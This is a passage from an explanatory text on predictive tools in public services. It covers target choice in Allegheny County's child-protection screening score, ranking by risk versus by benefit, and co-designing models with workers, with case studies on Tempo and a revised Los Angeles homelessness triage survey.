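| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

High-risk children had more injuries, though the association is modest and weaker for Black children. This could be because removal is a poorer proxy for harm among Black children, or because hospital staff recorded injuries differently. Cancer was used as a placebo test because abuse does not cause it, so a link would suggest that the score reflected something other than abuse. The developers concluded that there was no strong link, which is fair for the children as a whole. Among children who were not Black, however, the ratio was higher for cancer than for abusive injuries. Cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise,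 but the test result was less clear than the report suggests.

The hospital check does not address another difficulty. The developers trained the model to predict the current target using investigated families, so the score estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates. A screener considering closing a report needs to know the chance of harm if the county does not investigate. In many families, both chances will be high or both will be low. But if a single visit would get a struggling mother the help she needs, the chance of removal after an investigation is small, while the danger without one may be considerable. Her case is like that of the asthmatic patient, and an agency might reasonably want to rank families by how much a visit would help them instead of by their risk.

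### The risk that screeners were judging

In interviews with Kawakami and colleagues, nine of Allegheny's screeners and four supervisors described making decisions on evidence of immediate danger. Most screeners were not thinking about removal within two years when they took a call. One said that the two-year risk sometimes had very little to do with the decision in front of them. Another said, like the critics, that the agency's involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove a child.

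When researchers in the companion design study asked five workers whether the tool might be predicting a different kind of risk from the one they assessed, all five agreed that it was. A screener and a supervisor said they cared about safety over days to months, and the screener added that they asked whether a child would be harmed, not whether the child would be removed. Another screener, who believed the score reflected a family's involvement with public services, objected that a parent who keeps up with mental health treatment may be doing the right thing.

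All five people agreed, but the group was small and the question was leading, so their agreement is only limited evidence. However, the wider interviews support the same answer.

County managers had a different explanation. In 2018 a deputy director said that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation, and that getting them to trust a number on a screen was "a process". Kawakami and colleagues did find distrust, but they also found workers who thought it wrong in principle to base decisions on long-term risk, because that was not their job. Others liked the idea of a score that predicted further ahead than they did, but did not know how to use it. If a family seems safe this week and scores 17, the score has added something according to the developers' theory, but the theory does not cover what the screener should do.

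A child's risk of entering care can differ from how urgently they need help. Suppose a neighbour reports that a father with no record of any kind is drunk and about to drive his toddler home, and a school reports that a fifteen-year-old has stopped attending, and the county has ten years of files on the teenager's family. The teenager may well be more likely to enter care within two years, but the toddler needs help tonight. A supervisor in the study described real cases like the teenager's, in which truancy was the only allegation and the score was high because of everything else in the records.

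Screeners and the model estimate different things, so it is hard to say which is more accurate. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) note that existing measures of how well workers decide with such a tool are based on the outcome the tool predicts, which assumes that workers should learn to act as the tool does.

Laboratory research offers little help. *Ground(less) Truth* reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with predictive models, and 66 of them assumed that the proxy was the same as the construct it stood for, that the person knew nothing the model did not, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. None tested how to distinguish a worker who ignores a score because it predicts the wrong outcome from one who ignores it because they dislike algorithms.

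The developers and the county deliberately chose to predict longer-term risk, so the mismatch does not prove that removal is a bad target. They made this choice even though, as Vaithianathan and colleagues noted in 2017, there was no general agreement on how far screeners already looked beyond the current crisis in their assessments. The interviews show that, about five years after the launch, many of the people using the score had not accepted that choice or could not see how to act on it. Kawakami and colleagues recommend involving workers in choosing the target, and designers have since developed several methods for doing so.

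### How data scientists settle on a target

In late 2023, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. The data scientists mostly began with the data they had, tried a target, looked at the results and tried again, whereas textbooks on measurement recommend starting with the construct and then collecting data to fit it. The researchers call this approach bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand. The data scientists weighed five criteria when choosing a target.

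| Criterion | What it means | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The target reflects the construct | Hours in an emergency department are a doubtful measure of illness, because they also depend on staffing and crowding |
| Predictive performance | A model can predict the target well enough | One data scientist used an AUC of 70 percent as the cut-off for going ahead |
| Simplicity | Colleagues can understand and maintain it | An essay-scoring team kept a single target because a more sophisticated version made the software less reliable |
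| Resource requirements | The organisation can afford it | A maths-tutoring company made do with limited test scores because more testing would have taken up lesson time |
| Portability | It works in other places | A veterinary model used coarse health information so that different clinics could run it |

When a target wasn't good enough, they had five ways of changing it. The quickest was *piggybacking*, or borrowing from earlier projects. One data scientist working on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. Borrowing can also introduce flaws. The essay-scoring team adopted the most prominent measure of accuracy in its field, and its model almost never awarded the top mark of six. Some pupils rewrote their essays dozens of times trying to get it.

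*Composing* means combining several outcomes into one target. To measure students' "academic work ethic", one data scientist predicted their school grades from their test scores and interpreted lower grades than expected as a sign of poor work ethic. The results matched later drop-out and graduation rates fairly well. But a student who was ill or worked evenings could have the same shortfall.

In *swapping*, the data scientist replaces one outcome with another. A researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The new target was closely related to some of the model's inputs, so the model's apparent success may have been partly circular. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, and said that a clinical tool would have to meet a higher standard.

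*Bridging* is useful when a good measure exists but is scarce. The maths-tutoring company wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers, but only a small fraction of schools had supplied reading scores. Its data scientist used pupils' work on an early lesson as a substitute and checked it against the available reading scores.

Last, *refining* makes small changes to the definition of an outcome. Veterinary records had no settled rule for which animals counted as having a given disease, so one data scientist drafted definitions and reviewed the misclassified animals with a vet, adding rules as they went. They stopped after 20 to 30 rounds, when the definition covered the main features of the disease, even if about 10 percent of the labels were still wrong.

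The data scientists were more willing to compromise on validity than on predictive performance. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because performance can be measured with a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence. In the diabetes project, for example, the stated aim was still to predict complications, but the choice of complication depended on what the model could predict. Allegheny, by contrast, dropped new reports as a target, and the developers' main complaint was that this outcome had too little to do with serious abuse and neglect.

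The researchers recruited fifteen people through professional contacts and relied on their accounts of their own work, so the study cannot show how common each habit is. But it does show where people with direct experience of the cases already contribute. The vet could see from an animal's notes that the label was wrong. The essay-scoring team gave printed copies of pupils' essays to employees who used to be teachers and asked them to explain each mark.

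## Predicting risk or predicting who would benefit

Sending an investigator is meant to make harm less likely, but two families with the same risk can differ greatly in how much a visit would help them.

### Risk and benefit as potential outcomes

Statisticians express this distinction with potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible decision. For a given child, let Y(0) be 1 if the child would come to harm without a visit, and 0 otherwise. Let Y(1) be 1 if the child would come to harm despite a visit, and 0 otherwise. If X stands for the family's recorded features, then:

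risk = E[Y(0) | X = x]

benefit = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x]

The letter E means an average, and the part after the bar limits it to families with the features x. Risk is the share of children in these families who would come to harm if nobody visited. Benefit is how far that share would fall if an investigator visited all these families. Researchers usually call this benefit a conditional average treatment effect.

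Suppose a visit would lower the risk of harm to a child from 40 to 38 percent in family A and from 15 to 5 percent in family B, perhaps because family A already has a caseworker and a place in drug treatment, while nobody has offered family B anything. An agency that could visit only one of them would choose family A if it ranked by risk and family B if it ranked by benefit. Over a hundred such pairs of families, ranking by benefit would spare 10 children harm on average, compared with 2 for ranking by risk.

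Allegheny's score estimates the chance of removal after an investigation, which is closer to Y(1) than to either quantity. In the example, a model that predicts what happens after a visit would give family A 38 percent and family B 5 percent, favouring family A even more heavily than a true risk score would.

Nobody can observe how much a visit benefits a single family, because the agency either visits that family or does not. An agency could more easily estimate the average benefit for similar families by using a lottery to choose which ones to visit, then comparing harm between the visited and unvisited families.

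### The case for ranking by risk

Most tools for frontline workers predict risk, and there is a reasonable argument for this:

1. People at the highest risk have the most to gain from help.
2. Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk, because past records are enough to predict an outcome, while measuring an effect takes an experiment or strong assumptions.

An agency with too few places should therefore offer them to the people at highest risk. Some people would add that those in the worst position have the strongest claim to help, even if they would benefit less than others.

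The first premise is true whenever help lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. If a visit cut every family's risk by a quarter, family A's risk would fall from 40 to 30 percent and family B's from 15 to about 11, so the riskier family would gain more. The premise fails if the worst cases are too severe for a visit to fix, or if the riskiest families are already getting help.

### Whether benefit rises with risk

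In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the organisation ideas42 sent extra reminders to randomly chosen community-college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used the results to examine which students the university should have reminded if it could have reminded only half. Among the 25,167 students in the 2017 experiment, about 37 percent applied by the June deadline without the extra reminders and 43 percent with them. The table compares rules for choosing which half to remind, showing how much of the gain from reminding everyone each rule would have achieved.

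| Which half gets the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Students with the highest estimated benefit | About 68 percent |
| Students with the highest benefit in a model built on predicted applications | About 75 percent |

Ranking students by risk, with those least likely to apply first, did worse than choosing them at random. Athey and her colleagues suggest that a text message works best on people who were already close to applying. Students who had dropped out before the reminders went out responded less. Prioritizing the students most likely to apply would have worked well, but no one could have been sure of that before the experiment.

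*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes an experiment in Oregon with Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Coverage had no significant effect on average blood pressure, but a later analysis found that it improved blood pressure among people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care. An algorithm that ranked people by predicted cost, like the one Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied, would probably have put many of them near the bottom. For depression, however, older people with extensive health problems gained the most from coverage. A single programme can therefore help high-risk people most on one outcome and low-risk people most on another.

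Need and benefit also diverged in a cash-transfer programme in rural Kenya. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, predicted how much each of 4,749 eligible households would consume without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then compared the poorest half with the half that would gain most. The poorest half consumed 45 percent less per person, but the gain was 64 percent larger in the second group. Only about a quarter of the poorest half were also in the half that gained most.

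Household size was the best predictor of both how well off a household would be without the money and how much it would gain from it. Both were higher for large households. But every household received the same amount, and the poorest half averaged about three members while the half that gained most averaged about six, so a larger gain for the household did not necessarily mean a larger gain for each person. There was some evidence that poorer households gained more on an index of food security, which Haushofer and his colleagues think behaves like a measure per person.

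None of these studies concerns child protection, where an investigation can lead to anything from no further action to a child's removal. They show that an agency can't simply assume the first premise, but not whether its own riskiest families gain the most from a visit.

### How well researchers can estimate benefit

The second premise is better supported. A common way to estimate benefit is a causal forest, an algorithm that builds thousands of decision trees from different samples of an experiment's data. Each tree repeatedly splits people into groups whose responses to treatment differ as much as possible. In Inoue's hypothetical example, a treatment reduces adverse events by 3 percentage points among women over 65 and increases them by 2 points among men with lower blood pressure. To estimate the benefit for a new person, the algorithm compares the treated and untreated people who most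 often end up in the same group as that person.

These comparisons need a lot of data because an effect is a difference between two noisy averages. Athey and colleagues had tens of thousands of students, and their forest still exaggerated how much the benefit varied between students. When they compared estimated with actual differences in benefit, the slope was between 0.55 and 0.79 across the two years. A slope of 1 would have meant that the estimates were the right size.

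Researchers can disagree widely even when they have good experiments, as they have over blood pressure treatment. Two large trials randomly assigned patients to standard treatment, which aimed for a systolic pressure below 140, or intensive treatment, which aimed for below 120. The first trial enrolled 9,361 people at high risk of heart disease but without diabetes, and intensive treatment cut their risk of serious cardiovascular events by 25 percent. In the second trial, which enrolled 4,733 people with diabetes, the reduction was 12 percent, and the true effect might have been zero.

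In *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management*, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) combined the trials and reported that intensive treatment reduced risk much more when patients were chosen by estimated benefit than by blood pressure. Treating everyone with an estimated benefit above zero lowered the three-year risk of a cardiovascular event by 9.36 percentage points among those treated, compared with 1.65 points for treating everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 or more.

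The first figure, a 9.36-point reduction in risk, is probably far too high. In the combined data, 9.3 percent of patients on standard treatment had an event, against 7.7 percent on intensive treatment, a difference of 1.6 points. The benefit rule selected about 80 percent of all patients. If intensive treatment lowered their risk by 9.36 points, it must have raised the risk of the other 20 percent by about 30 points to leave an overall difference of only 1.6 points, and that would be an extraordinary amount of harm.

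An earlier and stricter test of the same trials found no advantage for either approach. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) tested three rules that ranked patients by risk and two that ranked them by estimated benefit. Any rule that needed training was trained on one trial and tested on the other. No rule was significantly better than chance at ranking the patients who benefited most at the top. The margins of error were wide, so some rules may still have worked a little. Xu, Ignatiadis and colleagues also reanalysed the two trials in *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (2022), and concluded that many of the links others had reported between patient characteristics and greater benefit may be false discoveries.

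Researchers can help solve this problem by combining a risk score with an experiment. They sort the participants by predicted risk and check how the benefit changes from the lowest-risk group to the highest. They then need to estimate only a few averages, instead of a separate effect for every combination of features. *Potential clinical impact of predictive modeling of heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024), a review of 65 reports on medical trials, suggests that the results are also more reliable. Among reports claiming that benefit varied between patients, the reviewers found the claim credible in 87 percent of those that sorted patients by risk and 32 percent of those that estimated benefit directly.

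The most successful rule for the student reminders was of this type. Athey and her colleagues first predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder. They then assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same number, and estimated that number from the experiment. If the number were 1.3, for example, a reminder would raise a 5 percent chance to 6.4 percent, a 50 percent chance to 56.5 percent and a 95 percent chance to 96.1 percent. Students with chances near the middle gain most, so they get reminders first under this rule.

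To do the same, a child-protection agency would need experimental evidence about the effects of visits. Few people would accept a lottery to decide which reports of serious danger get a visit. A lottery would be easier to defend for borderline reports, when an agency has more of them than it can investigate and its screeners disagree about which to choose. Less directly, the agency could compare similar families whose reports happened to reach a lenient or a strict screener.

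The second premise also overstates how much harder it is to predict benefit than risk in child protection. The university could see how students behaved when it sent them no extra reminders, but Allegheny's developers had no comparable records of families left alone, so even risk was hard to estimate. Until better evidence exists, workers may be the best available judges of benefit. In the trial reported in *Better Together?*, they seem to have considered both the risk and how much an investigation would help.

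### Giving priority to need

Ranking by benefit can seem unfair, because it can pass over a family that is hard to help even when its children are in far more danger than another family's. Haushofer and his colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to gains for poorer households.

One common formula for weighing need against benefit values consumption by its logarithm, so the household with the larger percentage gain takes priority. A household that goes from $100 to $120 gains 20 percent, and one that goes from $200 to $230 gains 15 percent. The first household takes priority, even though it gains $10 less. If the second household would instead reach $250, a 25 percent gain, it would take priority.

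In the Kenyan data, whether to target the poorest people or those who would gain most depends on how strongly a planner prefers to help the poor. Haushofer and his colleagues measure this preference by the smallest certain sum the planner would accept instead of a 50-50 chance of $100 or nothing. A planner who would insist on $50 gives poverty no extra weight, and would help everyone in the half that gains most but only 26 percent of the poorest half. At about $49, the planner might help 68 percent of the half that gains most and 54 percent of the poorest half. At $41, the figures are 35 and 91 percent.

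Few people are as cautious as the last planner, who by the same formula would swap a 50-50 chance of $1,000 for about $92. In the version published in 2025, Haushofer and colleagues therefore conclude that choosing households only by poverty is unattractive unless the planner has extremely redistributive preferences. Their 2022 working paper was less guarded, and rejected this approach even for highly redistributive planners.

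Agencies can also offer different kinds of help to different people. Inoue argues that finding high-risk people who gain little from a treatment is a reason to look for one that suits them better. Family A might need intensive help over many months. If so, an agency that gave the family a single visit because of its high score would use up the visit without solving the problem.

### More accurate predictions or more visits

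An agency could spend money on improving its model or on hiring more investigators. Suppose that among the invented agency's 100 weekly referrals, a visit would avert 0.10 expected harms in each of 20 families and 0.01 in each of the other 80. If the agency picked its 30 visits at random, it would reach about 6 of the 20 families. If a first model helped it reach 15 of them, the same 30 visits would avert 0.81 more harms a week, about three times the 0.28 that ten more random visits would avert.

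Once the agency has the model, adding visits may avert more harm than improving the model. A better version that reached 17 of the 20 families would avert another 0.18 harms. Ten more visits would avert another 0.37 if the next ten families on the current list included 3 of the 5 that the current model misses. That is about twice as much, although the visits may also cost more. If every family gained equally from a visit, ranking them would achieve nothing and only the number of visits would matter.

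In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied this trade-off mathematically and with German data on long-term unemployment. They aimed to find the people in greatest need, rather than those who would benefit most. They found that expanding capacity is often worth more than a small gain in accuracy, except when the existing predictions are very poor or almost perfect.

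Wisconsin's public schools have a system that predicts whether each pupil will graduate on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated it using nearly ten years of data. The system accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates slightly, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. An accurate warning helps a pupil only if the school can then offer effective support that it wasn't already offering.

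They also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently by looking only at pupils' schools and districts, because dropping out depends so heavily on where pupils live and study. If they are right, the state gained little from predicting individual outcomes, however accurate the predictions were. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Lydia Liu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that developers should design and evaluate predictive systems as interventions, looking at the decisions people make with them and what happens afterwards.

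### Predicting something other than a person's risk

A tool can also help a worker decide what to find out. Suppose, as before, that a needless visit is one ninth as bad as a miss, so the threshold for investigating is a 10 percent chance of harm. One report has an 8 percent chance, so the screener would close it, with an expected loss of 0.08. But the screener could first ring the school nurse, who has a one in five chance of having worrying news. That news would raise the chance of harm to 28 percent. Otherwise it would fall to 3 percent.

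After worrying news, the screener would investigate, with an expected loss of 0.72 × 1/9 = 0.08. After reassuring news, the screener would close the report, with an expected loss of 0.03. The average is 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.04, so the phone call halves the expected loss. Another fact might move the estimate only to 7 or 9 percent, which would be useless here because the screener would close the report either way. A tool could suggest the question most likely to change the decision for the better.

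*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes SepsisLab, a similar tool for hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors have to recognise early, often before they have all the test results. The researchers first asked clinicians why they had stopped using a sepsis score in their hospital's records system. They concluded that a tool should help with the steps before the final decision, such as forming hypotheses and gathering data. Their prototype predicts how a patient's risk will develop, shows how uncertain the prediction is and suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Six clinicians tried it and gave encouraging feedback, but the study did not test whether it improved diagnosis or patients' health.

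Agencies can also forecast demand for services. If a hotline expects many more calls when schools reopen in September, it can arrange cover in August. A housing agency could forecast how many families will need a place in each part of a city. Such forecasts can be useful without predicting anything about individuals, which avoids some of the moral objections to scoring people. They also suit parts of the job that a ranking leaves out. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) review earlier research on homelessness and unemployment services and note that decision-support tools tend to treat caseworkers as people who accept or reject clients. Caseworkers also speak up for clients and match them with services.

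Sivaraman and his colleagues studied a tool that predicts need by area. Pennsylvania keeps a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and researchers had trained a model on its records of more than 5 million patients to predict each person's risk of a fatal overdose. The team combined these predictions into a regional dashboard and showed it to 11 officials from three local health departments, who decide where to put preventive services. The officials liked the idea of connecting different sources of data, and thought the tool could help them argue for their priorities with other organisations.

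But the officials doubted that the model still fitted the epidemic in their own areas. Prescription opioids were a main cause of overdose deaths when researchers developed it, whereas a growing share of deaths now involves fentanyl and mixtures of illegally obtained drugs, which a prescription database is less likely to capture. The researchers showed officials the tool only after the model existed, mainly because busy health departments were unlikely to make time for design sessions without something working to look at. As a result, the data and the target were already in place when the officials raised their doubts.

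## How workers and designers choose together

The vet who spent 20 or 30 rounds redefining an animal disease with a data scientist was helping to choose a prediction target. Only trying out the finished software would not have changed that target. Developers may describe both activities as working with users, so it helps to define co-design fairly strictly.

### What counts as co-design

In co-design, workers and designers make design choices together, including what the tool should predict. Those choices must still be open when the workers join, and the workers' judgement must be able to change the result.

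In a consultation, by contrast, an agency asks workers what they think and then decides by itself. A county that surveys its screeners about a planned risk score and goes ahead regardless has consulted them, even if it read their answers carefully. In usability testing, researchers check whether workers can operate and understand a tool, for example whether a screener can find the score and knows that 20 is the high end. A tool could easily pass this test even if its score predicts the wrong outcome. In labelling, workers sort cases into categories so that developers can train a model on the results. A screener might mark 500 old reports as neglect or not neglect, using someone else's definition. If the screener can also change the definition, as the vet did, labelling becomes part of co-design.

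A harder case is an agency that signs a contract for a model that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and then invites ten screeners to a series of workshops on the new score. The screeners choose a bar over a dial and amber over red, and they replace the words "high risk" with "several earlier concerns". The agency adopts every suggestion, but the screeners have no say in what the model predicts.

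The screeners co-designed the tool's display, but they had no say in what the score predicts, which the agency had already chosen. Their decisions about the display were real ones, because wording and layout can affect what people do with a score. But screeners who assess danger over the next few days, as some in Allegheny said they did, would still get a two-year prediction, however it was displayed.

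Sometimes the law sets the target, as it largely did for New York's bail judges, and nobody at the workshop can change it. Workers can still help choose the rest of the model specification, such as which people the tool scores and when. Sharing a choice doesn't give workers a veto. Their proposals may be rejected for legal or budget reasons, but the process still counts as co-design if their arguments could have changed the decision.

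### A working procedure

Developers usually involve workers too late. In *Tempo*, Sivaraman, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2025) note that most studies with decision-makers take place after a team has built its model, when changing what the model predicts would undo much of the work. They add that Allegheny's developers built the first version of the AFST without much input from the people who would use it.

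The projects described below suggest a better order of work, although none of them went through every step.

1. Watch workers make real decisions. This produces a list of the choices they actually face, which may differ from the official one.
2. Map who decides what, when and with what information. The result is a timeline that shows when a prediction would have to arrive and which data exist by then. At a hotline, an investigator's notes come too late.
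3. List candidate targets, each with a time span and a data source.
4. Have workers judge past cases under each target. This produces a set of cases where the recorded outcome and the workers' judgement disagree, with the workers' reasons.
5. Build quick prototypes. A rough model for each remaining target shows whether the data can predict it at all.
6. Inspect subgroups. Workers look at the kinds of people whom each prototype ranks high or gets wrong. They may then change the specification, for example by leaving out people whom staff are already helping.
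7. Agree conditions for stopping, preferably before anyone becomes attached to a prototype. This produces a short written list of results that would end the project.

At the invented agency, screeners and a data analyst might start with four candidates.

| Candidate target | Time span | Data source | Screeners' main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from home | 2 years | Court records | Looks too far ahead and depends on what the agency does |
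| New confirmed report of harm | 90 days | Agency files | Counts only if someone calls again and an investigator visits |
| Hospital treatment for an injury | 90 days | Hospital records | Misses most neglect |
| No food or safe bed at the first visit | 1 week | Investigators' notes | Exists only for visited families, and investigators would need a new form |

The analyst picks 20 old reports that all led to a visit, so that the agency knows more about what happened next. Screeners read each file as it stood on the day of the call and mark 8 families as needing a visit. Courts removed children from 6 of the 20 families within two years, but the screeners marked only 3 of those 6. Hospitals treated injuries in 2 families within 90 days, and the screeners marked both.

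The screeners may be wrong, so the group shouldn't simply pick the target that agrees with them best. It would learn more by talking through the three removals the screeners did not expect. In one family the mother died a year after the call. The other two families had teenagers with long files, and on a second reading the screeners decide that they overlooked a real danger to one of the teenagers. The group might then add a fifth candidate target, removal within six months. Twenty reports are enough to show what people mean by a target, but far too few to show how well it works.

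The agency could agree to stop if the prototypes rank families no better than a simple count of earlier reports does. It could also agree to stop if the prototypes mainly flag families that screeners would visit anyway, or if nobody can name anything a screener would do differently after seeing the score.

Sivaraman and colleagues review a case in which hospital developers ran into both of these last problems with sepsis alerts. The first tool mostly flagged patients whom staff were already monitoring or treating. The developers then built one that predicted sepsis before it began, but clinicians liked it less and changed their treatment less often. This may have been because the patients were still stable when the alert arrived and the hospital had not established what staff should do about it.

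### Tempo and its three case studies

Tempo is a program that helps data scientists build prototypes quickly and lets people who know the work, such as doctors or pharmacists, criticise them. It has a query language for records with dates, in which a data scientist can write:

`count {Diagnosis} from #now - 30 days to #now at every {Visit}`

This counts a patient's diagnoses in the 30 days before each visit. The same instruction can take many lines of ordinary database code, which a pharmacist probably couldn't read. In Tempo, the pharmacist can see the 30-day window and object that it is too short. The data scientist uses the same language to define the target, the people to include and the moment of prediction, so changing a two-year target to a 90-day one means editing one line.

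Tempo then trains a model and reports its accuracy. It also trains a second model on only the five most important inputs. If that model performs at least 95 percent as well as the full one, Tempo displays a warning that a few facts may be enough to make the prediction. Workers may already know those facts.

Tempo's subgroup view lists groups, defined by simple rules, in which the outcome or the model's errors are unusually common. In a demonstration with public hospital records, one group was patients with more than 20 past admissions, who were over three times as likely as average to return within 90 days. Clinicians would already know that such patients return often. Users can remove a condition from a rule, or write their own, and see how the figures change. Because a search through thousands of groups will turn up some flukes, Tempo finds groups in one part of the data and calculates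 the figures it displays from another.

Sivaraman and colleagues tried Tempo on three projects. The simplest was for a start-up that made a browser extension for managing tabs and had logs from about 500 users. The first models predicted whether a user would return to a tab after at least five minutes, or after at least an hour. The team looked at the subgroups and suspected that the five-minute model reflected short-term habits. A product manager thought these were less useful and proposed predicting a return between one and five hours later, when it would be worth keeping the tab open. The team changed the target during the meeting, and the new model was about as accurate as the old ones.

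The second project, on sepsis in intensive care, kept its prediction target but changed which patients it included. The model used records of about 14,000 patients to predict who would receive vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in the next eight hours. A data analyst noticed that the groups with the most positive predictions always involved earlier use of vasopressors, which the treating doctors would know about. The analyst therefore excluded patients who had received the drugs in the past eight hours. A colleague went further and excluded everyone who had already received them, which made the model slightly more accurate.

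A clinician who reviewed the revised model found most of its patterns sensible, but doubted that anyone would start vasopressors because of a history of gout. The clinician suggested keeping the model's inputs unchanged and describing its behaviour in terms that doctors use. Another suggestion was to assess patients whenever an important clinical sign changed, which would have changed when the model made predictions.

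The third project ended without a usable model. Pharmacy researchers wanted to predict which home health care patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They had records for 7,537 patients, and their first prototype had an AUC of 58.5 percent. Tempo's warning showed that a history of heart failure, kidney disease or cancer accounted for most of what the model could predict. A pharmacy expert said this would surprise nobody, and it would be more useful to find preventable causes within each disease, such as patients not taking their medicines.

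The team used a rough prototype to test the experts' preferred specification on patients with kidney disease. Only 1,849 people qualified, too few for the model to work, and the AUC fell to 51 percent, barely better than guessing.

The pharmacy expert then suggested identifying patients who should go to a nursing facility instead of home. A clinical pharmacist pointed out that insurers largely decide where patients go, but thought a model might help staff make a better case to insurers. The team drew up a new specification that compares readmissions after each kind of care. The comparison would be hard to interpret because patients who go to nursing facilities are probably already frailer. The team would need to estimate the benefit of each kind of care, as well as the risk, to learn which patients would do better in a nursing facility and which at home.

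These case studies show encouraging speed but provide little evidence about frontline workers. Several of the eight people who gave feedback were specialists in data or statistics, and the researchers did most of the data preparation and built most of the early models. Nobody compared Tempo with an ordinary series of meetings, and Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether exploring more specifications leads to better tools.

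### Rewriting a housing survey in Los Angeles

Los Angeles counted about 69,000 homeless people in 2022 and has too little housing for them. Caseworkers used a 35-question survey called the VI-SPDAT to decide who had priority. OrgCode, the company that developed it, advised communities in December 2020 to phase it out. By then, researchers at two local universities had begun a three-year project to revise it, and published the results in *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR). The federal housing department requires the communities it funds to use a standard assessment, so Los Angeles could not easily go without one.

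The researchers set up a community advisory board of 20 people. About three quarters had been homeless, and more than half worked in homelessness services. A separate planning group of about 15 people represented public agencies and funders. The researchers also met with housing matchers, who pair people with vacant homes, to get feedback on the work.

Communities that use such surveys have rarely agreed on which risk the score should measure. In June 2021 the data scientists asked the advisory board what the tool should predict, and went through the outcomes available in county records, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. After discussions with both groups, the project chose "adverse events" as its target. A person counts as having had one if any of the following happens within two years of the assessment:

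- an emergency visit or a stay at a county hospital
- a stay in a county mental health crisis unit
- a jail booking or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
- death, as recorded by the medical examiner

The board had a real choice, but only among outcomes that county agencies record. Those records omit visits to private emergency rooms and people whose health slowly gets worse in a tent without any contact with officials. Jail bookings also depend on whom the police arrest. Since jail is part of the target, it is unsurprising that the revised questionnaire gives five points, more than for any other answer, to a person whom police have held for more than 24 hours in the past six months.

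The researchers also faced a version of the asthma problem. Some people in the old data had received housing after their assessment, which may have kept them out of hospital or jail, so the researchers adjusted the data to remove the estimated effect of housing.

Racial fairness was one of the project's aims from the start, because a local committee on Black homelessness had raised concerns about the survey. The researchers chose how to measure it. They used the generalised false negative rate, the average amount by which the tool underestimates people who go on to have an adverse event:

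rate = E[1 − *p* | Y = 1]

Here *p* is the predicted probability of an adverse event, and Y = 1 means that one occurred. If two people who had an adverse event were given predictions of 60 and 30 percent, those predictions were 40 and 70 points below 100 percent, and the rate is the average, 55 percent. A higher rate for Black clients than for white clients means that, among clients who had an adverse event, the tool gave Black clients lower scores on average.

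When the researchers aimed only for accuracy, the best questionnaire they found had an AUC of 64 percent. Making the rates more equal lowered the AUC to 60 percent. They saw how much accuracy to give up as a policy question, so they presented the results to the board and the planning group and used their feedback in the final version.

| | Old survey | Revised questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 19 |
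| AUC | 54% | 60% |
| Adverse events among the tenth of people with the highest scores | 49% | 57% |
| Gap in false negative rate, Black and white clients | 5.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap in false negative rate, Latino and white clients | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |

The old survey was barely better than chance at predicting this target, and the new one is still weak. As a benchmark, the researchers built a model with about 100 features, many from linked county records, which reached an AUC of 83 percent. But they wanted a tool that a caseworker could use with pencil and paper. Keeping to a short questionnaire therefore lowered AUC by about 19 points, while making the tool fairer lowered it by 4.

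The board and the planning group had more influence over the survey questions. The algorithm needed only nine, but both groups felt that such a short survey left out important subjects, so the researchers increased the number to 19. This request was easy to grant because the extra questions made little difference to accuracy or fairness.

Board members then looked for questions that were unclear, intrusive or likely to bring back trauma, and rewrote them. They voted on the alternatives and tried them out in role plays, with caseworkers interviewing members who had been homeless. The question about whether anyone has forced or tricked the person into doing something now comes with an assurance that they will not be punished for answering yes. The board also helped change how caseworkers conduct the interview. Caseworkers are now supposed to build some trust first, find a private place and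 offer a break after difficult questions.

Eighteen case managers tried the new version with 36 clients in 2022. When the researchers presented the results, community partners asked them to include more Black, older and transgender people, so the researchers recruited 13 more clients. Clients and case managers preferred the new version, but the pilot did not test whether it predicted adverse events. The accuracy figures come from answers to the old wording between 2015 and 2018. If people answer the new questions more frankly, their scores will change, and researchers will need new data to tell whether the predictions improve.

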